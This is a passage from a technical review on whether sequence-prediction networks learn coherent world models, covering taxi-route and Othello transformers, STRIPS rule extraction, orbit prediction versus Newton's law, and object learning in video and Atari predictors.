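|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

On ordinary trips between new pairs of points, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Its failure with detours shows that this ability did not depend on a usable map of the city.

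The low distinction recall of the first two networks is partly an artefact of the test, which counts every legal continuation, while a network trained on shortest routes should give pointless detours almost no probability. This doesn't explain the poor compression score, because the shortest route from a corner to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached that corner.

The random-walk network almost always distinguished different situations, but it treated equivalent ones as equivalent only half the time. When the researchers compared only the next turn, its compression score was 100%, so its predictions for equivalent situations differed only in later turns.

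The test is also strict, because a pair fails if there is even one disagreement in 1,500 turns (30 continuations of 50 turns each). If disagreements were independent, a rate of about one per 2,000 turns would be enough to fail half of all pairs. A network could therefore score 0.50 and still be nearly right almost everywhere.

Vafa and colleagues found some evidence against this charitable reading. They reconstructed a street map from each network's routes, using true streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

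### Longer training and other objectives

Teoh and colleagues returned to the random walks because they found that the original study's single pass through the data was too short for training to converge. They made six passes and compared the plain transformer with their own method, which adds a loss for predicting the next hidden state, and with multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several upcoming turns at once. In their detour test, random legal turns replaced 75% of the network's choices.

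| Training objective | Legal next turns | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with detours | Effective dimensions of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85.0% | 160.1 |
| Several turns | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95.0% | 57.7 |
| Next turn and next hidden state | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95.0% | 52.7 |

In the original study, the plain transformer scored 0.50 on compression and completed 74% of routes with this many detours. Part of its incoherence therefore probably arose because training stopped too early, and the usual description of these networks as having an incoherent map needs qualifying. But at a compression score of 0.65, about a third of equivalent pairs still led to different continuations.

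The added loss raised the score only to 0.71. This is consistent with the belief-state theorem, which guarantees that the state is sufficient for prediction but not that all equivalent histories lead to the same state. Multi-token prediction matched the added loss on detours but scored no higher on compression than the plain transformer, so a network can become more robust without passing this test more often.

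Longer training does not seem to make up for narrow data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a plain transformer for 30 passes through the shortest-route data. It produced valid routes 99.3% of the time, but its compression score was 0.108, almost the same as in the original study.

Zhong and colleagues also compared hidden states on smaller graphs of 100 nodes, where their transformers navigated with about 97% accuracy. In a random graph, the plain transformer's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 when two routes led to the same node with the same goal, and 0.01 when both the node and the goal differed. Equivalent histories therefore produced somewhat more similar states, but not identical ones, even though the transformer navigated well.

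Predicting four steps at once raised the similarity to 0.44, but an objective that favours merging equivalent states can also merge states that should stay separate. In a small example, one route goes from A through C to E and another from B through D to E. A linear model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened the connection from A to D, which never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that E comes two steps after A reinforced both as possible steps in between. On the Manhattan routes, predicting eight turns raised the similarity of equivalent states from 0.693 to 0.820, while distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.293.

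### What carries over to a new task

These tests measure what a trained network predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead tested how it learns something new. They gave each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the copies' predictions for histories outside the training set. If the original network organises histories by state, its copies should predict the same label for histories that lead to the same state.

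The table shows three made-up learners on a line of positions, after four such tasks. The agent starts at position 1, so both "right" and "right, right, left" lead to position 2, and "right, right" leads to position 3. Each cell lists a learner's predictions, one digit per task.

| Learner | Right (position 2) | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
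| Splits one state in two | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Merges two states | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |

The score for respecting state measures how often predictions agree for histories that lead to the same state. The ideal learner's predictions always agree, while those of the learner that splits a state agree only half the time, as they would by chance. The score for distinguishing state measures how often predictions differ for different states. The ideal learner's predictions differ half the time, because the labels are random, while those of the learner that merges states never differ. Vafa and colleagues scale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

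Some networks had trained on random moves along a line of five positions, where the agent could step left, step right or stay, and others on random Othello games. The table compares them with networks of the same design that received only the labelled examples.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
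| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

On the line, learning to predict moves clearly helped the LSTM. The same training made the transformer's internal states more similar for equivalent histories, but slightly worse at separating positions. The transformer did worse than all four other designs, each of which carries a fixed-size state from step to step. This fits the idea that limited memory encourages a model to merge equivalent histories.

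In Othello, training on move prediction did not change the transformer's score for respecting the board, and it lowered the score for distinguishing boards. There are reasons to doubt Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. The labels in these tasks are random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to make similar predictions for similar boards, which would lower its distinguishing score. The test also used reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so many of its boards were probably similar.

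Training on moves helped a great deal on tasks that depend on the board in a more natural way. It raised the transformer's accuracy at learning which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better bias scores also transferred better, but they give the correlations without their signs. For a task about discs on the edge of the board, the correlation recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks is −0.96, so networks with higher combined scores tended to be less accurate. One untrained recurrent network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the correlation remains negative without it. The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence that the networks lack a usable representation of the board. The paper's results on planetary orbits concern laws of motion, a separate matter.

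### Positions that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by their legal next moves. On the five-position line, this would give three groups: position 1, where the agent cannot step left; position 5, where it cannot step right; and positions 2, 3 and 4, where every move is legal. The middle columns of the table show how two moves separate the positions in the last group. The final two columns add a sensor that detects whether the agent is at either end.

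| Position | Legal next moves | Left twice | Right twice | Sensor after one step left | Sensor after one step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, right | Illegal | Legal | – | Off |
| 2 | All | Illegal | Legal | On | Off |
| 3 | All | Legal | Legal | Off | Off |
| 4 | All | Legal | Illegal | Off | On |
| 5 | Left, stay | Legal | Illegal | Off | – |

A network that predicts perfectly at every step cannot treat positions 2, 3 and 4 as one state, because after another step its state would not indicate whether it had reached an end. All the networks' top predictions on the line were legal, but this is no evidence that they had solved the problem, because "stay" is legal everywhere and a network that always predicted it would also score 100%.

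The training loss gives the network only a mild incentive to track the position better. The moves are random, and the position affects only which of them are possible. In the long run, a network that ignored the position would have an average loss of about 1.09 nats per move, and one that tracked it perfectly would have 0.97.

As expected, the networks distinguished different positions less well when those positions had the same legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for pairs with different legal moves. The LSTM's scores were 0.873 and 0.952, and the transformer's scores on Othello were 0.458 and 0.625. A network that completely merged positions with the same legal moves would have scored 0 on those pairs, so the tendency to merge them is only partial.

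Distance is another possible explanation on the line. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network with an accurate map of the line would also tend to extend a label to nearby positions. Comparing positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3 would remove this difference in distance.

Othello provides somewhat more direct evidence. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. The networks had apparently kept enough information to work out the next move, but less of the other information about the board.

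If the model had to predict an observation after each action, this kind of grouping would cause more prediction error. With the end sensor, an action-conditioned predictor has to distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4, because one step left or right gives a different combination of readings for each. But on a line of seven positions, the middle three would again have the same next observations, and only longer sequences would tell them apart. With observations, the predictor can still group positions that have the same next observations, rather than those with the same legal moves. These groups are finer only if the observations are informative.

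If every position had its own colour, a network that confused two positions would immediately make large errors. But it could also read its position from the current colour, without remembering how it got there. The informative case is one where positions look alike but their surroundings differ.

The letter scenes and the grid world of Rambaud and colleagues are cases of this kind, since letters and objects repeat. The recurrent letter network handled new routes well, but the standard transformer often mispredicted the contents of revisited squares. Evidently, observations do not guarantee that different routes lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues trained their networks on the five-position line with the moves alone. A direct comparison would train the same networks with and without a sensor, then measure both bias scores.

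### Planning rules from action sequences

In classical planning, a state is a set of true statements, so two histories are equivalent exactly when the same statements are true at the end of both. STRIPS, a notation for planning problems, describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. For example, to stack block A on block B, the gripper must be holding A and nothing can be on B. Afterwards, A is on B and the gripper is empty.

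In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible, given the actions before it. They then extracted STRIPS rules from the networks and gave the rules to ordinary planning software.

One of their designs has the notation built in. It has a separate attention head for each statement, and its parameters directly represent what each action requires and changes. The other is a standard transformer with a different form of attention, called stick-breaking, and no information about the positions of actions in the sequence. Let $r_j$ be the relevance of the earlier action $j$ to the current action, which comes at step $i$. The weight on $j$ is this relevance multiplied by one factor for each action in between, so a relevant later action reduces it:

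$$w_j=r_j\,(1-r_{j+1})(1-r_{j+2})\cdots(1-r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the gripper picks up a block and later puts it down. Both actions affect whether the gripper is holding the block, so both have a relevance of 1. The later action gets a weight of 1, and the earlier one gets a weight of 0 because its product includes $1-1$. This suits STRIPS, where only the last action to change a statement determines whether it is true. Ignoring everything before that action is one way to make different histories equivalent.

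The table shows results for a world with eight blocks. Training sequences had up to 50 actions (not counting those that set up and test the state), and the longer test sequences had up to 200. A prediction counted as correct only if the network was right about every action in the sequence.

| Transformer | Training sequences | Longer sequences | Planning with rules from short sequences | Planning with rules from long sequences |
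|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick-breaking attention | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, absolute positions | 99.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard, relative positions | 99.8% | 36.3% | 100% | 0% |

The special attention was thus important for longer sequences but not for learning the rules. On short sequences, the standard transformers contained enough information for Núñez-Molina and colleagues to extract rules that worked in every planning problem they tried in this world. The design with STRIPS built in was less reliable. With initial states described the same way, it classified only 54.4% of the training sequences correctly on average, probably because it was harder to optimise.

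The training data contained more information than a plain list of moves. About half the actions in the training sequences were impossible and labelled as such, whereas records of Othello games and taxi rides contain only legal moves. Special actions at the beginning set the initial state, and others at the end tested whether each statement was true. A sequence could end after any number of actions, so the final tests worked much like occasional observations of the complete state.

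The researchers also used the tests to extract states. After every action in a training sequence, they had the transformer predict which tests would succeed, and treated the predictions as the current state. This is close to the predictive state representations of Littman and colleagues, in which a state is a list of predictions for selected tests. Two histories with the same predictions therefore get the same extracted state by construction, even if the transformer's activity differs between them. The researchers then turned the states into rules by majority vote over many sequences, which can remove occasional errors in the predictions.

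## Whether good prediction recovers the law of motion

The planning rules that Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted from transformers describe which statements an action makes true or false. A law of motion has to give amounts, such as how sharply a planet's path bends at a given distance from its star, and hold for paths that never occurred in training. A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly could have learned either Kepler's account or Newton's. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Newton derived the same ellipses from a force that also explains tides and falling objects.

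### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In the same study as the five-position line, Vafa and colleagues also trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens), each with one star and up to ten planets. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that no planet would move.

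By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force. On our own solar system, where they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, its answers for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

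For comparison, they used a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force in a new situation from the two most similar situations with known forces. The same search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the examples were sufficient when similar situations could be identified from the true values.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples all came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, so a search that returns a new formula each time has probably just failed to find any short formula that fits.

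The simple model also had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the planet's mass. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so very little about $m_1$ can be inferred from the positions, although the force is proportional to it. The transformer could have learned how the mass affects the force only from the two force values per test orbit that Vafa and colleagues added to its training data. The missing mass can't explain the failure on our solar system, though, because there they scaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion depends on both masses. The search returned $m_1/e^r$, a force that at least weakens with distance, but it does so at the wrong rate and doesn't depend on the second mass.

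A model can contain a law and still not apply it to a new task, so this kind of failure does not prove that the law is missing. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models' answers for the other points did not follow Newton's law either, although all three could surely have stated it.

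### Reading the force without retraining

Further training might also have damaged what the orbit network had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network. The table gives the results on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
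|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The frozen network contained far more information about the force than the retrained one could output. Internò and colleagues found that retraining had weakened the encoding of speed and distance in the units it changed most. They attribute this to the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. The probe learned from more varied orbits, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the data.

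Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is weaker. One formula that fitted the probe's output was $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term, and they selected it from several candidates. Another candidate, which was simpler, was

$$F\approx\frac{1}{1/r+1.16}$$

This force grows with distance. On our solar system, the probe's correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus. The network seems to encode much information about force, but there is little evidence that it encodes the law.

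The same paper reports that networks trained to predict simulated gas flows encode the gas's internal energy. In one of the simulations, that energy is 1.5 times the pressure, which the network receives as an input, so being able to read it out is little evidence that the network has learned the law by which the gas moves.

### Smooth positions and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what would have to change for a transformer to learn the force, beginning with the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so they don't encode which bins are close together, and the network has to learn this from the orbits.

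It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token vectors of the original network, it recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. In small experiments with sine waves, the error of the map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Under this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

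Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker because the force depends on distance. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have been able to use the tokens well enough. Internò and colleagues could also read much of the force from a later layer.

The simplest remedy is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that it did so because small errors grew when the network ran on its own predictions, until the planet fell into the star or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target. The network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs, and with the right amount of noise it predicted better than the best token-based network at every training set size they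 tried.

Even so, the network represented the force precisely only when its memory was limited. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from networks with different memory lengths.

| Quantity | $R^2$ with two positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

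### Why the ellipse wins

Two positions are enough to predict the third if the network can work out the force. The difference between them gives the velocity, and the star's pull then bends the path. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet that circles its star at distance 1 and speed 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by $1\times0.2^2=0.04$, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. With only two positions to work from, a network needs something equivalent to this correction.

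With 100 positions, the network can also predict the next one without computing the force. All the positions lie on one ellipse with the star at a focus. The network can estimate the ellipse's length, width and direction from the past positions, find where the planet is on it, and calculate where the planet will be one time step later. In the data of Liu and colleagues, every star had the same mass, so the length of the ellipse also determined how long an orbit takes. The probes found the ellipse's parameters in the network, but this doesn't prove that the network follows exactly these steps.

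The network with the long memory also predicted more accurately, particularly many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to noise. If each recorded position is off by about 0.1 in each coordinate, extending a straight line through the last two positions gives an error of about 0.22, which is more than the planet travels in one step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

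This is a serious problem for the idea that better prediction leads to the mechanism behind the data. Here the training loss favours the network that represents the ellipse over the one that represents the force. More data or training would not obviously reverse this, since the ellipse describes every orbit in the data exactly. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, so their program did not need to calculate a force.

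The two solutions contain the same information about an undisturbed planet. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse, and these in turn determine its position and velocity. Either description is therefore enough to predict the planet's motion. The difference between the solutions matters when something happens that never occurred in the training data.

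### What the short memory adds

Nobody gave the two-position network a formula for gravity or trained it on forces. If "alone" excludes only such direct help, the result supports the hypothesis. But whoever set the memory length knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and velocity. Prediction with a long memory led to a different solution, so the force emerged from prediction combined with a well-chosen limit on memory.

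Limiting the network's memory to two observations may not work elsewhere. In the systems of Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times that of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's velocity but don't show how strongly its star pulls, so the network would need at least a third. An agent in a kitchen needs a much longer memory to know where it last saw the kettle. The limit would also have made the letter scenes of Ventura and colleagues unsolvable.

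Because all the stars have the same mass, the force per unit of planet mass depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive. A successful probe therefore shows that the network has turned the position into a form from which the force is easy to read, but not that the network uses the force to make its predictions. To show that, one would have to alter the force represented inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly, as researchers did with the discs in Othello.

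### If the agent could push the planet

These experiments test passive prediction, because all the orbit data come from planets following undisturbed paths. In an action-conditioned version, an agent could push the planet, and the predictor would receive each push as an input.

The planet from the example above circles the star at distance 1 and speed 1. The agent gives it a short push in the direction it is moving. The next table shows how the same push affects two planets, one twice as heavy as the other and both far lighter than the star.

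| | Lighter planet | Heavier planet |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit before the push | Circle at distance 1 | Circle at distance 1 |
| Speed just after the push | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Greatest distance from the star afterwards | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Time per orbit (6.28 before the push) | 8.95 | 7.39 |

A network that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions predicts the wrong orbit here, because nearly all of those positions lie on the old circle. It would predict that the lighter planet is at distance 1 on the far side of the star, when the planet is at distance 1.5. A network that uses the force needs only the new velocity, since the star's pull at each distance has not changed.

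The push also reveals the planet's mass. Doubling the mass doubles both the star's pull and the planet's resistance to it, so the undisturbed orbit stays the same. But the same push gives the heavier planet only half as much extra speed. Representing mass therefore helps a predictor trained on pushes of known strength, whereas mass could barely be inferred from the data given to the network of Vafa and colleagues. If the data recorded each push as a change in speed, mass would again make no difference to the predictions.

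Occasional pushes might not be enough to favour learning the force over fitting ellipses. The network could learn to discard everything before the last push and fit a new ellipse to what follows. This would work well if most of the training data were long undisturbed stretches. If the agent pushed at every step, no stretch of the path would be an ellipse, and the network would have to combine the star's pull with the push each time. It could still store the result as a constantly changing ellipse, because the state can still be recoded invertibly. But its update rule would have to agree with Newton's law for every push in the data.

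This argument only concerns what the loss would reward. No published experiment appears to have repeated the orbit comparison with pushes, so nobody knows whether adding them would lead a transformer with a long memory to represent the force.

### Machines with known forces

The closest test uses robots and jointed mechanisms instead of planets. Gu and Yan (2026), in *FoLaSim*, built a simulator that records the applied forces along with the motion. They prove a general version of the point about the planet's mass. Multiplying a machine's inertia, friction and potential energy by the same factor leaves its free motion unchanged but divides its response to an applied force by that factor.

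They use this to make pairs of machines that look identical and differ only in density. Their predictors take as input a recorded episode of a machine's motion and the forces on it, then forecast its motion under new forces. An episode from a different-looking machine with the same law cut the forecast error from 7–34 milliradians to 2–5. An episode from an identical-looking machine with a different density helped little. The predictors had therefore learned to infer something about the law from the effects of forces, although they received exact joint angles and a map of which joints corresponded.

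Accurate forecasts did not always follow a single law. One recurrent network's forecasts were off by only 0.0031 radians (about 0.2 degrees). Gu and Yan fitted one law to its forecasts under some patterns of force and tested that law on its forecasts under others. The law left 0.38 newton-metres of torque unexplained, compared with 0.0083 when they applied the same method to the simulator's own motion. Another network's forecasts fit a single law almost perfectly, but that law was incorrect.

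These results are evidence that adding actions is not enough by itself. The recurrent network received the applied forces and predicted well, yet its forecasts were not consistent with a single law. *OneWorld* (2026) adds training terms so that a model's predictions for different actions can share one physical explanation. The added terms improved agreement between predictions in its tests, which suggests that ordinary training had allowed them to be inconsistent.

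Training data again make a large difference. When Gu and Yan trained a small model of a robot arm on data in which the law of motion varied, it learned to infer the current law from a recorded episode, but when they trained it on a single law, it did not use the episode. A network trained on only one law can absorb that law into its weights, and nothing in its training requires it to represent what could be different.

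A designer can also build the form of the law into a model. *LaWM* (2026) uses the equations of classical mechanics to compute motion in video from a learned energy function and learned forces, and treats a robot's actions as additional forces. Given the same coordinates, it was about as accurate as predictors without this structure on familiar kinds of motion, but it transferred better to kinds absent from training.

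### Collisions, hidden objects and video

Orbits are smooth, but everyday objects collide and disappear behind one another. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained three types of network on 590 simulated sequences of free motion, collision and occlusion, and kept another 310 for validation and testing. The networks received the positions and velocities of two objects over eight frames, without actions or images, and predicted the next eight.

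All the networks predicted better than a baseline that assumes constant velocity. The transformer's squared error was 30% to 36% of the baseline's, and the recurrent network's was 66% to 73%. A probe on the hidden states always identified which of the three kinds of event was taking place.

Liu and Chen then removed the direction in the hidden state that their readout associated with contact. Predictions around collisions got worse in all nine trained networks, and on average by more than when they removed a random direction. Removing the direction associated with hidden objects also made predictions worse, but removing a matched random direction made them even worse. So the networks appear to use specific information about contact, while the evidence for object permanence is mixed. Neither result tests whether the networks learned a law of motion, because a network can represent that two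 balls have touched without its predictions conserving their momentum.

An earlier paper, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), tested more directly whether prediction recovers the law of motion. It trained video generators on simple simulated scenes, such as a ball rolling at constant speed. The generators received the first few frames and produced all the others together, so this was neither action-conditioned nor strictly next-step prediction.

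For speeds within the training range, a generator with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 measured on the true videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. Larger networks and a hundred times more data did not reliably reduce it. This corresponds to failing the earlier kitchen test, in which a cup slides faster than any in training.

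The mistakes resembled copying from the nearest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one generator on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed it slow balls, some of which suddenly reversed direction in its predictions. In another test, the training data contained only slow and fast balls, and the generator made medium-speed balls drift towards one of those two speeds. When the gap between the training speeds was smaller, it predicted the speeds in between correctly.

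Variety in the training data helped more than quantity alone would suggest. In scenes where several objects fall and collide, people judged 67% of the generated videos of new object combinations physically abnormal when the training data covered six combinations. The share fell to 10% when the training data covered 60 combinations and included ten times as many videos. Covering more combinations can thus make a model much more useful, whether or not it has found the law of motion.

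Video generators have improved greatly since then. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cites a generated clip of a basketball that falls and deforms realistically as it bounces down stairs. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated clip because the text prompt specified it, so a convincing clip is not evidence that the model has learned a law of motion.

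Gu and Yan avoided this problem by changing a mechanism's density but not its appearance. None of the four video models they tested, all of which accept robot actions, adjusted its forecasts correctly. In one model's forecasts the mechanism barely moved, and in another's a robot arm appeared across it. The models that could use an earlier clip benefited more from a clip of a mechanism that looked the same than from a clip of a different-looking mechanism with the right law. The test was severe because the abstract linkages looked nothing like the models' training scenes.

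Models trained on suitable data gave a different result. Gu and Yan trained their own image-based models on linkages of a single density. In two of five runs, the model benefited more from a clip with the right law than from one with the right appearance. When the training data included three densities, this happened in all five runs.

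## Whether objects and relations emerge from pixels

The letter network received ready-made letters, and the orbit networks received each planet's coordinates. A predictor that works from pixels receives only a grid of brightness values, so it has to find the objects before it can learn how they relate. When a cup slides across the counter, it may soon cover none of the pixels it covered before, and nothing in the input marks the old and new pixels as belonging to the same cup.

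People who report that a network has learned about objects can mean different things. They may mean that object information is decodable, so a probe can find the cup's position in the network's state. They may mean that objects have separate representations, so one part of the state represents the cup and another the kettle, and changing one part leaves the other unchanged. Or they may mean that the network generalises to new combinations, so it predicts correctly when the cup and the kettle are in an arrangement that never occurred in training. A network can have any of these properties without the others. The network in the earlier example stored the sum and difference of two positions, so both positions were decodable, but neither was stored as a separate number.

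### What the pixel loss rewards

A frame from a simple ball game might have 100 × 100 pixels, with a black background (value 0) and a ball drawn as a white square of four pixels (value 1). The usual pixel loss is the average squared error over all 10,000 pixels.

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0 | 0 |
| Correct background, no ball | 4 | 0.0004 |
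| Correct background, ball in the wrong place | 8 | 0.0008 |
| Correct ball, background too bright by 0.02 | about 4 | about 0.0004 |

Leaving the ball out of a predicted frame adds no more pixel error than a barely visible mistake in the background's brightness, although the ball decides the game. Putting the ball in the wrong place adds twice as much error as leaving it out, because the prediction is then wrong both where the ball is and where the model wrongly puts it.

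Uncertainty weakens the incentive further. Suppose the ball is equally likely to appear in any of ten places that don't overlap. The prediction with the lowest expected error is a faint grey patch of brightness 0.1 in all ten, with an average error of 0.00036. Predicting no ball gives an error of 0.0004, so using all the available information about the ball's position reduces an already tiny loss by only a tenth.

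A predictor that leaves out a predictable ball still has a higher loss than one that includes it, so the argument about perfect predictors is unaffected. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and almost any improvement to the background lowers the loss more than including the ball would.

### What early video-game predictors lost

In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, Oh et al. (2015) trained networks on about 500,000 frames from each of five games to predict the next frame from recent frames and the player's action. Training began with predictions one step ahead and later extended to five. The networks predicted the movement of vehicles and of the object under the player's control, sometimes for hundreds of steps. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, they also predicted its jump from the top of the screen back to the bottom.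 But they had trouble with small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders. Oh et al. attribute this to the small squared error that a missing bullet causes.

The same problem affects the evaluation. A version of the network without action input could not predict the controlled object, yet in four of the five games its squared error was not much worse than that of the action-conditioned networks. When a trained game-playing program had to play on predicted frames instead of real ones, it scored much better with the action-conditioned networks than their small advantage in squared error would suggest.

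These networks had no slots, but they learned one division between objects. Each action entered the network as a list of factors that multiplied the features of the frame. For the submarine game Seaquest, Oh and colleagues separated the roughly 40% of factors that varied most between actions from the rest. With only the high-variance factors on, the network predicted the movement of the player's submarine and left everything else at its average colour. With only the remaining factors on, it predicted the changes in the fish and background correctly but left the submarine in place. Action-conditioned training had given the controlled object a partly separate representation, while the fish, which no action moved directly, all remained in the other group.

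In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) studied ten Atari games with five million training frames each. They varied how often the network received the real previous frame during training instead of its own prediction. When training used only real frames, moving objects disappeared from rollouts in several games, though usually not the object the player controlled. In Seaquest, the existing fish quickly disappeared and no new ones entered, probably because each real frame already contains the fish, so the network has little need to keep them in its state.

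Training on the network's own predictions fixed this in Seaquest but created a new problem in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network lost the ball, but its long-term pixel error didn't reveal this, because it was as low as that of networks trained on a mixture of real and predicted frames. Mixed training avoided this problem, and a person could play Breakout inside the network for 350 steps with correct ball movement and scoring.

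In Ms Pacman, the network had trouble tracking several ghosts that moved independently. Chiappa and colleagues concluded that a uniform network is not the best design for scenes made of independent parts, and suggested building in separate memories for the parts.

### A model with slots and a graph

In *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) built such a network and then removed its parts one at a time. Their main test is a 5 × 5 grid with five objects of different shapes and colours. At each step, the agent pushes one object one square up, down, left or right. The push has no effect if another object or the edge of the grid blocks it.

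The encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its last layer produces five maps, one for each slot, and each map can highlight the pixels of one object. A second network, shared by all slots, turns each map into two numbers, $z^k$, which are just enough to represent a position.

A graph network predicts how the slots change. It has one function for pairs of slots and one for single slots:

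$$e^{(i,j)}=f_{\text{edge}}(z^i,z^j)$$

$$\Delta z^j=f_{\text{node}}\Big(z^j,\;a^j,\;\sum_{i\neq j}e^{(i,j)}\Big)$$

Here $a^j$ is the push on object $j$, or a list of zeros if the agent pushed something else. Suppose a red square is at (1, 1), a blue triangle is at (2, 1), and the agent pushes the square to the right. The pair function can signal that the triangle is in the way, and the node function can then predict no movement. Without the pair function, the prediction for the square would depend only on its own position and the push, so the network could not predict that the move would fail.

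The loss compares slots, not pixels. It adds two terms:

$$H=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k}\big\|z^k_t+\Delta z^k_t-z^k_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

$$L=H+\max(0,\,1-\tilde H)$$

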